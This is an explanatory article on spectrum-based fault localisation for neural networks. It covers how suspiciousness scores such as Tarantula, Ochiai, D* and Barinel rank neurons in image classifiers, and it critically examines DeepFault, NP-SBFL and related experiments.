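# Suspicious neurons in image classifiers: spectrum-based scores and their stability across misclassifications

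## Fault localisation in programs and in neural networks

In spectrum-based fault localisation, a debugging technique, a programmer runs a set of tests, records which parts of the program each test executes, and ranks highest the parts that run often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) applied the technique to neural networks in *DeepFault*. They ranked neurons, the small computing units that make up a network, and called the highest-ranked ones suspicious, meaning most likely to be responsible for errors such as an image classifier labelling a cat as a dog. The scores can be calculated for neurons without much trouble, but it is harder to justify calling a neuron responsible, because in debugging that claim rests on facts about programs that may not hold for networks.

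### How an image classifier reaches a decision

Eniser and colleagues used convolutional networks for their experiments on photographs. These networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Transformers have largely replaced them since then, as Li, Adeli and colleagues note in their Stanford course slides, *Image Classification with CNNs* (2025). Convolutional networks are still easier to follow step by step than transformers.

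A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is stored as a block of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A filter is a smaller block of numbers called weights, for instance 5 × 5 × 3. The network places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, and adds up the 75 products and a constant. The resulting number is high when that patch of the image resembles the pattern in the filter. The network repeats this at every position where the filter fits. A 5 × 5 filter fits at 28 × 28 positions, so it turns the image into a 28 × 28 grid of numbers, called a channel. A layer with six filters produces six channels.

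The network then applies an activation function, commonly the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The next convolutional layer takes the six channels as its input, and each later one takes the channels produced before it. Pooling layers between them may shrink the grids, for example by keeping only the largest number in each small square. Filters in the first layer tend to detect edges and colour contrasts, while deeper ones detect larger structures such as eyes or letters.

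Near the end, the network flattens the remaining numbers into one list and passes them to dense (fully connected) layers. Each unit in a dense layer computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer. The last layer has one unit per class, which outputs the score for that class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. If the prediction differs from the true label, the network has misclassified the image.

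A neuron is a unit that outputs one number for each input. This definition is unambiguous in a dense layer. In a convolutional layer, a neuron can be either a whole channel, with its grid reduced to one number such as the average, or a single position in a channel. The six filters above make 6 neurons under the first definition and 4,704 under the second, so it matters which definition an experiment used.

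A training program, not a programmer, sets the weights. It goes through a large set of labelled images and adjusts all the weights together in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels.

### Finding a wrong line in a program

The five-line program below shows how the debugging technique works. It should print the distance between two numbers, but line 4 adds x and y instead of subtracting x from y. Five tests, each a pair of values for x and y, give three correct answers and two incorrect ones. A dot means that the test ran the line.

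| Line | Statement | 5, 2 (pass) | 4, 4 (pass) | 0, 3 (pass) | 2, 5 (fail) | 1, 4 (fail) | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read x and y | • | • | • | • | • | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | d = x − y | • | • | • | • | • | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | if d < 0, do line 4 | • | • | • | • | • | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4 | d = x + y | | | • | • | • | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5 | print d | • | • | • | • | • | 0.50 | 0.63 |

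The last two columns hold suspiciousness scores from two well-known formulas, both of which rank the faulty line, line 4, first. Tarantula divides the share of failing tests that ran the line by the sum of that share and the share of passing tests that ran it. Both failing tests and one of the three passing tests ran line 4, so its score is 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. Every test ran the other lines, so they score 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Ochiai divides the number of failing tests that ran the line by the square root of the product of the total number of failing tests and the number of tests that ran the line. Line 4 scores 2 / √(2 × 3), or about 0.82, and the other lines score 2 / √(2 × 5), or about 0.63.

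Neither gives the wrong line a perfect score of 1, because the test with 0 and 3 runs that line and still passes, since 0 + 3 happens to equal 3 − 0.

The idea is older than the use of either formula in debugging. In their survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), de Souza, Chaim and Kon credit Collofello and Cousins with the first technique that used the paths executed by tests to locate faulty code; it compared a set of passing tests with a single failing one. Eagan, Harrold and colleagues at Georgia Tech presented Tarantula, a tool for colouring source code, in *Visually Encoding Program Test Information to Find Faults in Software* (2001). A year later, in *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization*, Jones, Harrold and Stasko explained why the colours had to be graded. They had first tried three: red for lines that only failing tests ran, green for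 lines that only passing tests ran, and yellow for lines that both ran. On a 13-line program with one wrong line, no line came out red, and the wrong line was one of several yellow ones. On a continuous scale from red to green, it was the reddest line. They also used percentages instead of raw counts. A line run by all 10 failing tests and 20 of 200 passing tests looks fairly safe by raw counts (10 against 20) but dangerous by percentages (100% against 10%).

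Akira Ochiai (1957) compared the species of sole found at different places around Japan, using a coefficient that he credited to Otsuka: the number of species two places share, divided by the geometric mean of the numbers of species at each. *An Evaluation of Similarity Coefficients for Software Fault Localization* (Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund, 2006) brought the coefficient into debugging. Each line of code is given a column with a 1 for each test that ran it and a 0 for each that did not, so a line run by only the last three of five tests has the column 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. If the last two tests failed, the column for failures is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. This second column describes an imaginary line that ran only in the failing tests, and the task is to find the real line that most resembles it. The failing tests and the tests that ran the line correspond to the two places, and the tests in both groups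 correspond to the shared species. On a standard set of small faulty programs, the Ochiai coefficient reduced the amount of code to inspect by 5 per cent on average compared with the next best formula, and by up to 30 per cent in particular cases.

### What the ranking relies on

A suspiciousness score is only a correlation. It can lead to a diagnosis because the program contains a wrong line. A programmer can point to line 4, compare it with what the program should do, and see the mistake without looking at the tests again. The line is also wrong whichever test is run, as much for 0 and 3, where the answer is right by luck, as for 2 and 5. Replacing it with d = y − x fixes both failures.

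Researchers have mostly tested the technique on programs where these conditions hold by construction. Every faulty program in the set that Abreu and colleagues used contains exactly one fault, and they excluded versions in which that fault spanned more than one place. De Souza and colleagues found that studies across the field also tend to use small programs with one fault each. Real programs contain an unknown number of faults, so two failing tests may lead to two different lines, both of which may be faulty.

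Faults are harder to locate in real code. In *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, Smytzek and Zeller (2026) tested five formulas, including Tarantula and Ochiai, on 310 bugs from real Python projects. The repair changed the top-ranked line in only about 15 per cent of cases, and at least one of the top ten lines in 47 per cent. Most of the bugs had only one failing test. Smytzek and Zeller also warn that a feature of a program's execution can separate failing runs from passing ones perfectly and still mark a symptom of the fault rather than its cause. A high score is therefore weak evidence of where the fault is, even when a faulty line certainly exists.

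A trained network that misclassifies images may have no faulty part. Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024), in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, point out that a wrong classification does not necessarily indicate a bug, since no statistical model can guarantee perfect accuracy. Eniser and colleagues studied three classifiers that correctly labelled between 70.1 and 76.1 per cent of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each network therefore misclassified roughly 2,400 to 3,000 images, which can happen without anyone having made a mistake.

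A neuron has a place in a layer, but one cannot tell that it is wrong by looking at it. Line 4 conflicts with a specification, whereas there is no specification for what a particular weight should be. Training set that weight jointly with all the others (more than 411,000 of them in the smallest of the three classifiers), and its value might have been a good one if some of the others had been different.

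It is also doubtful that a neuron that is wrong on one image must be wrong on all of them. A neuron that responds to pointed ears may push a pointed-eared dog towards "cat", but it may also be a large part of why the network recognises cats at all. Silencing it could cause more errors than it fixes. Nothing in the five-line program depends on line 4 in this way.

Neural networks also need a substitute for the idea of a part "running". Morovati and colleagues observe that typically all the lines of a deep learning component execute on every run, so code coverage reveals few differences. Neurons likewise all compute an output for every image. Calculating the four counts behind a suspiciousness score therefore requires deciding how high a neuron's output must be to count as active.

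### Three things called a fault

De Souza and colleagues quote the standard software engineering definitions, in which a fault is an incorrect step, process or data definition in a program; an error is a difference between a computed value and the correct one; and a failure is what the user sees when the system does not do its job. Software engineers do not always follow these distinctions. Jones and colleagues, for example, used "errors", "bugs" and "faults" interchangeably. In work on neural networks, "fault" has at least three meanings.

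A fault in a neural network is often a mistake in the training program or its settings. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares tools that look for such mistakes, including a wrong learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training), an unsuitable loss function or a missing layer. This kind of fault is the most like an ordinary bug, because it comes from something a person wrote, and someone can change that and retrain the network. Several different changes may work equally well, though.

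Other work treats a fault as a set of badly chosen weights in a trained network. Eniser and colleagues use this meaning when they describe suspicious neurons as ones whose weights "have not been calibrated correctly". In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) also search for "faulty neurons" and faulty convolutional filters to change their weights, but they rank them by estimated contribution to the output rather than by counts of activity. Their main worked case is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants through the training data to force a chosen wrong answer. In this case, they compare the faulty network with a clean one. The clean network is an advantage because it provides something like a specification for the weights, but none is available for ordinary errors such as confusing cats with dogs.

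Finally, some writers use "fault" for the bad behaviour itself. Morovati and colleagues describe a fault in a deep learning program as a deficiency in its behaviour, which in the older vocabulary would be a failure. Machine learning researchers would call a wrong prediction an error.

Suspiciousness scores for neurons are used to look for badly set weights. The training program may have no bugs, and the wrong predictions are already known, since the scores are computed from them. Here, "error" means a misclassified input, and "fault" means whatever in the weights is supposed to have caused it. It is an open question whether a given error can be traced to a fault in a few specific neurons.

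### From lines to neurons

*DeepFault* was the first attempt to identify suspicious neurons with the methods of spectrum-based debugging. Eniser and colleagues count how often each neuron is active on correctly and incorrectly classified inputs, put the counts into formulas such as Tarantula and Ochiai, and select the neurons with the highest scores. They select a group rather than a single neuron because a network's output combines the contributions of many neurons, so one defective neuron would explain little. They consider the selected neurons undertrained and think their weights need further adjustment.

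They analyse each class separately, on the grounds that images of the same class produce similar patterns of activity. All misclassified cat images therefore go into one calculation, whether the network labelled them dog, frog or deer. The resulting list of suspicious neurons may reflect a weakness common to all these mistakes, or it may combine several lists that each fit only one kind of mistake. The scores alone do not distinguish the two cases.

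The five-line program has two failing tests, one with 1 and 4 and the other with 2 and 5. When either is left out, line 4 ranks first with a Tarantula score of 0.75. The result is the same because line 4 caused both failures. The six research questions in *DeepFault* do not include the corresponding check for a network, which is whether the neurons ranked highest for one error also rank highest for the next.

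## How a neuron's suspiciousness score is computed

Eniser and colleagues compute a score for each neuron from four counts and call the k neurons with the highest scores suspicious. They tried k from 10 to 50 on their CIFAR-10 networks, and from 1 to 10 on smaller networks trained on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. Nearly every step involves a choice that can change which neurons are labeled suspicious.

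### The four counts

The four counts together are the neuron's hit spectrum. The first letter of each name stands for active or not active, and the second for the success or failure of the network:

- *as*: images on which the neuron is active and the network is right
- *af*: images on which the neuron is active and the network is wrong
- *ns*: images on which the neuron is not active and the network is right
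- *nf*: images on which the neuron is not active and the network is wrong

Take a network that classifies 700 of 1,000 test images correctly and 300 wrongly, which is close to the accuracy of the smallest CIFAR-10 network in *DeepFault*. Three of its neurons might have these counts:

| Neuron | *as* | *af* | *ns* | *nf* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | 240 | 350 | 60 |
| B | 7 | 30 | 693 | 270 |
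| C | 700 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 1,000. Since the counts for all neurons come from the same images, *as* and *ns* always add up to 700, and *af* and *nf* to 300.

The second letter describes only the network's prediction, not the neuron's contribution to it. When the network labels a cat as a dog, *af* increases by one for every neuron active on that image, including those that pushed the decision towards "cat". The counts also don't measure how strongly a neuron responded, so an output just above the threshold counts as much as one a hundred times larger.

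Computing the counts takes little time. *Efficient Hit-Spectrum-Guided Fast Gradient Sign Method* (Rashedi and Schupp, 2025) represents the state of a whole layer as a list of ones and zeros, one entry per neuron. If the network classified the image correctly, the method adds this list to *as* and a copy with the ones and zeros swapped to *ns*; if not, it adds them to *af* and *nf*. For a dense network with ten layers of 100 neurons, it processed 20 batches of 64 images in 0.25 seconds, compared with 27 seconds for the original DeepFault program, partly because it scored only one layer.

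### When a neuron counts as active

All four counts depend on the output threshold for treating a neuron as active. Eniser and colleagues mention a predefined threshold without giving its value. Rashedi and Schupp set it to 0 and found that this already gave a reasonable spread of scores within a layer. They expect a higher value to be useful when most neurons in a layer are active on most images. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) also counts a neuron as active when its output exceeds 0.

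Zero is a natural threshold for a network that uses ReLU. A neuron whose output is set to zero passes nothing on to the next layer, which is the closest equivalent to a line of code that does not run. The networks in *DeepFault*, however, used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. A sum of −3 becomes −0.03, so an inactive neuron still has a small effect on the next layer. A threshold of 0 still separates positive sums from negative ones. It would be useless with a sigmoid, an older activation function whose output always lies between 0 and 1, because every neuron would be active on every image.

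Another reason to prefer a threshold of zero is that a fixed threshold above zero makes the scores depend partly on the scale of a neuron's output, which can change without affecting the network's predictions. In a network with ReLU or leaky ReLU, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doubles its output but leaves the predictions unchanged. The neuron may then be active on many more images if the threshold is 0.5, but its counts stay the same if the threshold is 0.

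A threshold of zero can hide differences between neurons that respond to nearly everything. Suppose neuron C has a positive output on all 1,000 images, but its output exceeds 0.5 on 200 of the misclassified images and only 140 of the correctly classified ones. Its Tarantula score is 0.50 with a threshold of 0, which makes it look harmless, and 0.77 with a threshold of 0.5, which makes it look rather suspicious.

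This problem is worse in convolutional layers. When a whole 28 × 28 channel counts as one neuron, a single number, such as the average or the maximum, represents all 784 outputs. After ordinary ReLU, both are above zero if any output is, so with a threshold of 0 the channel is active if its filter responds anywhere in the image. Even if each position had only a 1 per cent chance of being positive, independently of the others, the channel would be active on more than 99.9 per cent of images.

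Treating every position as a separate neuron avoids this but splits one detector into hundreds of neurons. A pointed ear then adds to a different neuron's counts if the cat sits slightly further to the right. Eniser and colleagues do not specify how they handle convolutional layers.

### Which layers to score

Eniser and colleagues score the neurons in all hidden layers. They leave out the input layer because its values are the pixels, which they regard as correct by construction. They also leave out the output layer because its units only add up weighted values from the layer before and, in their view, have limited influence on the decision.

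The second reason is debatable, because training adjusts the weights leading into the output layer like any others, and those weights directly affect which class the network predicts. A better reason is that output units would get high scores trivially. The unit for "dog" has, by definition, the highest output whenever the network misclassifies a cat as a dog.

Other methods score fewer neurons at a time. Rashedi and Schupp choose one layer in advance. Hashemifar and colleagues rank each layer separately and take the top k from each, so their lists always include suspects from every layer. DeepFault ranks all hidden neurons together, so its suspects may all be in one or two layers.

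### Four formulas

Eniser and colleagues used Tarantula, Ochiai and a third formula called D\*. Hashemifar and colleagues used the first two and Barinel.

| Measure | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | (*af* / (*af* + *nf*)) / (*af* / (*af* + *nf*) + *as* / (*as* + *ns*)) | The share of wrong images on which the neuron is active, divided by the sum of that share and the corresponding share of correct images |
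| Ochiai | *af* / √((*af* + *nf*) × (*af* + *as*)) | The number of wrong images on which the neuron is active, divided by the geometric mean of the number of wrong images and the number of images on which the neuron is active |
| D\* | *af*³ / (*as* + *nf*) | The cube of the number of wrong images on which the neuron is active, divided by the number of images that count against suspicion |
| Barinel | 1 − *as* / (*af* + *as*) | Among the images on which the neuron is active, the share that the network gets wrong |

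The images that count against suspicion in D\* are the correct ones on which the neuron is active and the wrong ones on which it is not. For the three neurons above, the formulas give these scores:

| Neuron | Tarantula | Ochiai | D\* | Barinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.615 | 0.570 | 33,717 | 0.407 |
| B | 0.909 | 0.285 | 97 | 0.811 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.548 | 38,571 | 0.300 |

Each of the three neurons comes first under at least one formula, although the network, the images and the errors are the same throughout.

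Tarantula ranks B first because B is active on 10 per cent of the misclassified images and 1 per cent of the correctly classified ones, which gives a score of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 0.91. The score depends only on the ratio between these two shares, so B scores high even though it is inactive on 270 of the 300 errors and its activity could explain at most a tenth of them.

Ochiai also accounts for the share of all errors on which the neuron is active. The square of the Ochiai score is this share multiplied by the Barinel score, which is the share of errors among the images on which the neuron is active. B has a Barinel score of 0.81 but is active on only 0.10 of the errors, so its squared Ochiai score is 0.08. A has a Barinel score of 0.41 and is active on 0.80 of the errors, so its squared Ochiai score is 0.33 and it ranks above B.

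D\* ranks C first, which is hard to defend. C is active on every image, so its activity can't help distinguish errors from correct classifications. It ranks first because the score rises steeply with the cube of *af*, so being active on 60 more errors than A outweighs being active on all 700 correct images. The star in the name stands for the exponent, which the user chooses. Eniser and colleagues chose 3 as one of the most widely explored values. With an exponent of 2, A would rank first, with a score of 140 against 129 for C.

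Always-active neurons also score fairly high under Ochiai. Their score is the square root of the network's error rate, here √0.3 = 0.548, so other neurons are less likely to outscore them when the network is wrong more often. If the test set held 300 correct and 300 wrong images, and A were active on the same shares of each as before, the always-active neuron C would score 0.707 and A 0.702. Eniser and colleagues compute the scores separately for each class, so always-active neurons may rank higher in classes that the network misclassifies more often.

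All four formulas give higher scores to neurons whose activity goes with errors, but a neuron can also cause an error by failing to respond. If the network misclassifies a cat as a dog because a neuron that detects whiskers stayed inactive, the image adds one to that neuron's *nf*. This lowers its Tarantula, Ochiai and D\* scores and leaves its Barinel score unchanged.

In debugging, researchers can find out which formula works best by planting faults. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (Henry, Pradhan and Choukir, 2026) is mainly about faults in computer networks, but it also reports results for 2,880 simulated programs with one faulty statement each. Ochiai ranked that statement first in 29 per cent of the programs, D\* with an exponent of 2 in 27 per cent, Tarantula in 18 per cent and random ranking in 1.4 per cent. The three formulas differed less in how often they ranked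 it in the top five, which they did in 53, 49 and 50 per cent of the programs respectively. An ordinary image classifier has no planted faulty neuron, so researchers can't check in this way whether A, B or C should rank first.

### Why Tarantula and Barinel name the same neurons

Tarantula and Barinel give different scores to A, B and C but put them in the same order. This happens whenever all neurons share one test set. Let R be the number of images that the network gets right and W the number that it gets wrong. Both are the same for every neuron. Dividing the top and bottom of each formula by its numerator gives:

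Tarantula = 1 / (1 + (W / R) × (*as* / *af*))

Barinel = 1 / (1 + *as* / *af*)

Only the ratio *as* / *af* differs between neurons. Both scores fall as this ratio rises, so both formulas rank the neurons from the lowest ratio to the highest. The ratio is 0.23 for B, 1.46 for A and 2.33 for C. Two neurons that tie under one formula also tie under the other.

Experiments by Hashemifar and colleagues confirm this. They ran DeepFault with different formulas on six networks with three values of k, altered images to excite the neurons on each list, and recorded the network's accuracy and loss on the altered images. Identical lists should give identical results, and all 36 accuracy and loss figures for Tarantula match those for Barinel to the last digit printed. For the top 10 neurons of the smallest CIFAR-10 network, for example, the accuracy is 42.28 per cent with both formulas and 47.80 per cent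 with Ochiai.

Hashemifar and colleagues say the two formulas perform comparably. They also suggest that Barinel's consistency with the other measures supports their approach, since different measures may be identifying similar regions of the network. For DeepFault, the match between Tarantula and Barinel cannot provide such support, because it follows from the algebra and would occur even if the scores had nothing to do with the causes of errors.

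### Ties and neurons without information

Neurons with the same four counts get the same score under any formula. Neurons that are active on every image therefore all tie with each other, and so do dead neurons, which are active on none. For dead neurons, Tarantula, Ochiai and Barinel divide zero by zero, so the program has to assign a score by convention, such as 0. D\* gives them 0 directly. A score of 0 puts dead neurons at the bottom of the list, where they do no harm.

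Tarantula and Barinel also give a score of 1 to any neuron that is active on at least one misclassified image and no correctly classified ones. A neuron that is active on just one misclassified image, which may be a coincidence, therefore ties with a neuron that is active on all 300, which would be a remarkable find.

Ties are more likely when there are few errors, because *af* can then take few values. The MNIST networks in *DeepFault* were between 95 and 96.6 per cent accurate on 10,000 test images, which leaves 34 to 50 errors per digit on average. Many neurons can easily have similar or identical counts when the calculation covers only one digit.

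Eniser and colleagues break ties in favour of the layer closer to the output, because they argue that neurons there learn more meaningful representations of the input. This preference may be sensible, but it adds no evidence about the errors. If ties decide many of the k places, the list partly reflects the tie-breaking rule. The rule also does not resolve ties within a layer.

In the simulation of program faults by Henry and colleagues, the number of statements tied with the faulty one was the best predictor of whether the method would find the fault. They tried to break ties in Ochiai's ranking using the program's structure, specifically which statements depend on which. This raised the share of faults ranked first only from 29.2 to 30.2 per cent, and slightly increased the average amount of code a programmer would have to inspect. A preference for deeper layers is a cruder use of structure,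 and there is no comparable evidence that it helps.

### Scoring only the neurons that mattered for a prediction

DeepFault counts a neuron as active on an image even when the neuron has little effect on the prediction. Hashemifar and colleagues try to correct this with a method called NP-SBFL, which scores only the neurons that were important for the network's decision.

They identify these neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining individual predictions. It starts from the score of the predicted class, say 10, and divides it among the neurons in the previous layer. Each neuron's share, called its relevance, is proportional to its contribution to the score, which is its output multiplied by the connecting weight. The method then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons one layer further back, and so on to the input. The relevances in each layer add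 up to 10. Some may be negative, because some neurons lowered the predicted class's score.

In each layer, NP-SBFL selects the smallest group of neurons whose combined relevance exceeds a set fraction of the class score. Hashemifar and colleagues call these neurons critical and set the fraction to 0.7. If the class score is 10 and a layer has five neurons with relevances of 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1, the first two are critical because their combined relevance of 8 exceeds 7. The critical neurons may differ from image to image. NP-SBFL uses them to build the hit spectrum, then links the k highest-scoring ones in each layer into a path through the network.

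The filter makes sense for wrong predictions. When the network misclassifies a cat as a dog, the filter keeps the neurons that did most to support "dog" and drops those that favoured "cat". Each neuron's counts now add up to the number of images on which it is critical, which may be 400 for one neuron and 90 for another. The totals R and W are therefore no longer the same for every neuron, so Tarantula and Barinel may rank the neurons differently.

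With the filter in place, Barinel's results diverged from Tarantula's and became almost identical to Ochiai's. Hashemifar and colleagues tested two versions of NP-SBFL, which differ in how they alter images to excite the suspicious neurons. Across both versions, six networks and three values of k, Ochiai and Barinel had the same accuracy in 31 of 36 cases. Their lists often contained the same neurons with different scores, whereas Tarantula's contained a distinct set, particularly in convolutional networks. Hashemifar and colleagues infer that Ochiai and Barinel "share a common underlying principle but vary in sensitivity".

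The formulas suggest a simpler explanation, though Hashemifar and colleagues do not draw this inference. Their networks use ordinary ReLU. A neuron with an output of zero contributes nothing to the next layer, so its relevance is zero and it cannot be critical. Every critical neuron therefore has a positive output and counts as active. If the counts include only images on which the neuron is critical, *ns* and *nf* are both zero. Ochiai then simplifies to √(*af* / (*af* + *as*)), the square root of Barinel. Taking the square root changes the scores but not their order, which would explain why Hashemifar and colleagues found the same neurons with different scores.

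The same reasoning implies ties in Tarantula's scores. If *ns* and *nf* are zero, the neuron is active on 100 per cent of both its correct and its wrong images, so its score is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Every neuron that is critical on at least one image of each kind would get this score. Tarantula's distinct set might then result more from how the program sorts tied neurons than from any special sensitivity of the formula.

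Hashemifar and colleagues' pseudocode only partly supports this explanation. It counts a neuron as active when its output is at least the threshold, whereas their text requires an output above 0. Since a ReLU output is never negative, the pseudocode would count every neuron as active on every image when the threshold is 0. *ns* and *nf* would again be zero, and Ochiai would again be the square root of Barinel.

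However, the pseudocode also departs from the text by adding to the success counts only when the network classified the image correctly and the neuron was critical. All other cases go into the failure counts, even correctly classified images on which the neuron was not critical. Combined with the stricter rule in the text, this would let inactive neurons add to *nf*, and the simple relation between Ochiai and Barinel would no longer hold.

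The published results do not establish which version the program used. For the middle-sized CIFAR-10 network and the top 10 neurons, one version of NP-SBFL gave an accuracy of 48.18 per cent with both Ochiai and Barinel, as expected if their lists were identical. But the share of altered images that activated a path of suspicious neurons was 26 per cent with Ochiai and 0.06 per cent with Barinel, and these shares should also have been equal if the lists and the altered images were the same. The near-identical accuracies and the direct comparison of lists fit the explanation, but the figures for activated paths contradict it.

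### How far the lists differ between methods

Hashemifar and colleagues also compared the suspicious neurons DeepFault identified using Ochiai with those NP-SBFL identified using Tarantula. The two lists shared many neurons in the fully connected MNIST networks and far fewer in the convolutional ones. The researchers attribute this partly to the simpler structure of the MNIST networks. They also argue that DeepFault measures the correlation between neuron activity and errors, while NP-SBFL measures how much neurons contribute directly to the size of the error.

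The second description is too strong, because relevance measures a neuron's contribution to the score of the predicted class, whether the prediction is right or wrong. NP-SBFL still ranks the critical neurons by counting their activity on correctly classified and misclassified images. The comparison also changes both the method and the formula, so it cannot show how much of the difference comes from the relevance filter.

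The lengths of the lists may explain part of the pattern. NP-SBFL selected 10 neurons in each MNIST layer, and those layers have 20 to 30 neurons, so a neuron picked at random would have a 33 to 50 per cent chance of being on the list. In the CIFAR-10 networks, NP-SBFL selected 50 neurons per layer, but the dense layers have 128 to 512, so the chance is 10 to 39 per cent. Some drop in agreement would therefore be likely even if neither method found anything real.

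### Where in the network the suspects lie

Eniser and colleagues found that in an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 20 neurons, most of the 10 most suspicious neurons were in layers four to eight, whichever formula they used. They found the same tendency towards deeper layers in their other MNIST networks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because layers four to eight contain 100 of the 160 hidden neurons, so most of a randomly chosen list would probably be there too. The rule for ties also favours deeper layers.

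In the largest CIFAR-10 network, Eniser and colleagues found that the top 50 neurons were spread differently across the layers depending on the formula. With D\*, most were in the early hidden layers; with Tarantula, they were not. These early layers are convolutional, since the network has only one dense hidden layer. D\* may favor them because it gives high scores to neurons that are active on nearly every input, and the edges that early channels detect occur in almost every photograph. Eniser and colleagues do not test this, but they use the difference in location to explain why exciting the neurons selected with D\* caused misclassifications in their CIFAR-10 networks no more reliably than exciting random ones.

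Using information beyond the four counts can also change which part of the network has the most suspicious neurons. In *ArchRepair*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for the part of ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, that most needed repair. They divided the network into blocks of consecutive layers, calculated Tarantula scores from its predictions on CIFAR-10 and counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring neurons were in each block. Block 1, near the input, had the most. They then multiplied each score by a factor based on the neuron's gradient, which measures how strongly a small change at that neuron would affect the loss on misclassified images. The factor is large when the gradient is far from the network's average. After this adjustment, block 4, near the output, had the most suspicious neurons.

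Qi and colleagues prefer the adjusted scores, partly because the original ones were unstable. When they varied the number of misclassified images, the distribution of suspicious neurons across blocks changed considerably under Tarantula alone and much less after the adjustment. This stability does not make the adjusted scores more accurate. They also found that the average gradients changed little with the number of misclassified images, so multiplying by a gradient factor could stabilize the ranking even if it ranked the wrong neurons highest.

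They therefore also repaired each block in turn. Repairing block 4 raised the accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0 to 88.3 per cent, while repairing block 1 raised it only to 85.4 per cent. This favours the adjusted ranking over the original one, at least for first place. The results fit the rest of the adjusted ranking less well. Block 2 had only one of the 50 highest-ranked neurons and block 3 had 17, yet repairing block 2 raised the accuracy to 86.4 per cent and repairing block 3 raised it only to 85.1 per cent.

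## What happens when suspicious neurons are driven up

Suspiciousness scores are correlations, so Eniser and colleagues also tested whether the neurons they had selected cause errors. They slightly altered correctly classified images to raise the outputs of these neurons, then counted how many the network still got right. If the neurons pass on bad information, amplifying them should cause more errors than amplifying neurons picked at random. Two later methods use the same alteration without the comparison to random neurons, which makes their results harder to interpret.

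### Changing an image to excite chosen neurons

The method alters an image by gradient ascent. For each pixel value in the image, a neuron's gradient gives how fast the neuron's output would rise if that value increased a little. Suppose the output rises by 0.3 for each unit of brightness at one pixel and falls by 0.1 at another. With a step size of 10, the method brightens the first pixel by 3 and darkens the second by 1, which raises the output by about 1. The network's weights stay the same.

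DeepFault averages the gradients of all k suspicious neurons and changes the image once. Eniser and colleagues limit each pixel's change to 10 per cent of its range, so a person would still recognise the image. Researchers call the changed image adversarial if the network now misclassifies it.

A single change to an image can't always raise the output of every selected neuron, because brightening a pixel may raise one neuron's output and lower another's. On average, the altered images raised the outputs of 91 to 99 per cent of the selected neurons in the MNIST networks and 88 to 92 per cent in the CIFAR-10 networks.

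### The results for DeepFault

The 2019 experiment covered three MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, with five values of k for each. Every accuracy figure for a suspiciousness formula comes from 100 altered images, ten per class. The figures for random neurons come from 500 images over five runs, and these neurons were distributed across the layers similarly to the suspicious ones. The networks classified all the images correctly before they were altered, and the table gives the percentage still classified correctly afterwards.

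| Network | k | Tarantula | Ochiai | D\* | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 | 1 | 26 | 16 | 20 | 59 |
| MNIST_1 | 10 | 23 | 20 | 23 | 75 |
| MNIST_2 | 1 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 49 |
| MNIST_2 | 10 | 40 | 23 | 26 | 86 |
| MNIST_3 | 1 | 16 | 10 | 13 | 39 |
| MNIST_3 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 87 |
| CIFAR_1 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 90 | 79 |
| CIFAR_2 | 10 | 47 | 47 | 100 | 84 |
| CIFAR_3 | 10 | 62 | 88 | 92 | 91 |

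Tarantula and Ochiai did much more damage than random selection on five of the six networks. On CIFAR_3, the largest, only Tarantula clearly beat random selection. Ochiai's advantage of three percentage points was well within chance for samples of this size.

Eniser and colleagues report that Tarantula and Ochiai differed significantly from random selection on every network and for every k. But with 50 neurons on CIFAR_3, any such difference for Ochiai was in the opposite direction to the one expected. The network performed better on images altered to excite Ochiai's neurons, with a loss of 0.04, than on images altered to excite random neurons, with a loss of 0.48.

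D\* did no better than random on the CIFAR-10 networks, but its test was weaker because the altered images raised the activation of only 65 to 81 per cent of the neurons it selected, compared with 91 to 97 per cent for the other two formulas. Its neurons may have been harmless, or the method may not have excited them enough to reveal any harm.

Eniser and colleagues conclude from these results that the selected neurons are "actually suspicious and, hence, their weights are insufficiently trained". The results for random neurons already give a reason to doubt this. In MNIST_3, exciting one randomly chosen neuron made the network misclassify 61 per cent of the digits, yet few people would conclude from this that most of the network's neurons are badly trained.

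### How fair the random baseline was

Driving up random neurons did less harm as their number, k, grew. On MNIST_3, accuracy rose from 39 per cent with one random neuron to 87 per cent with ten. A likely reason is that driving up each of ten unrelated neurons requires a different change to the image, and the average of these changes does not drive any of them up very well.

Suspicious neurons seem to conflict less with one another. When Eniser and colleagues altered MNIST images to excite only the most suspicious neuron, they also raised the outputs of 78 to 90 per cent of the top ten, depending on the formula. Part of the gap at k = 10 may therefore arise because the suspicious neurons respond to similar patterns, regardless of how good their weights are. The comparison at k = 1 avoids this problem, and the gap there is smaller but still substantial, except for D\* on MNIST_2.

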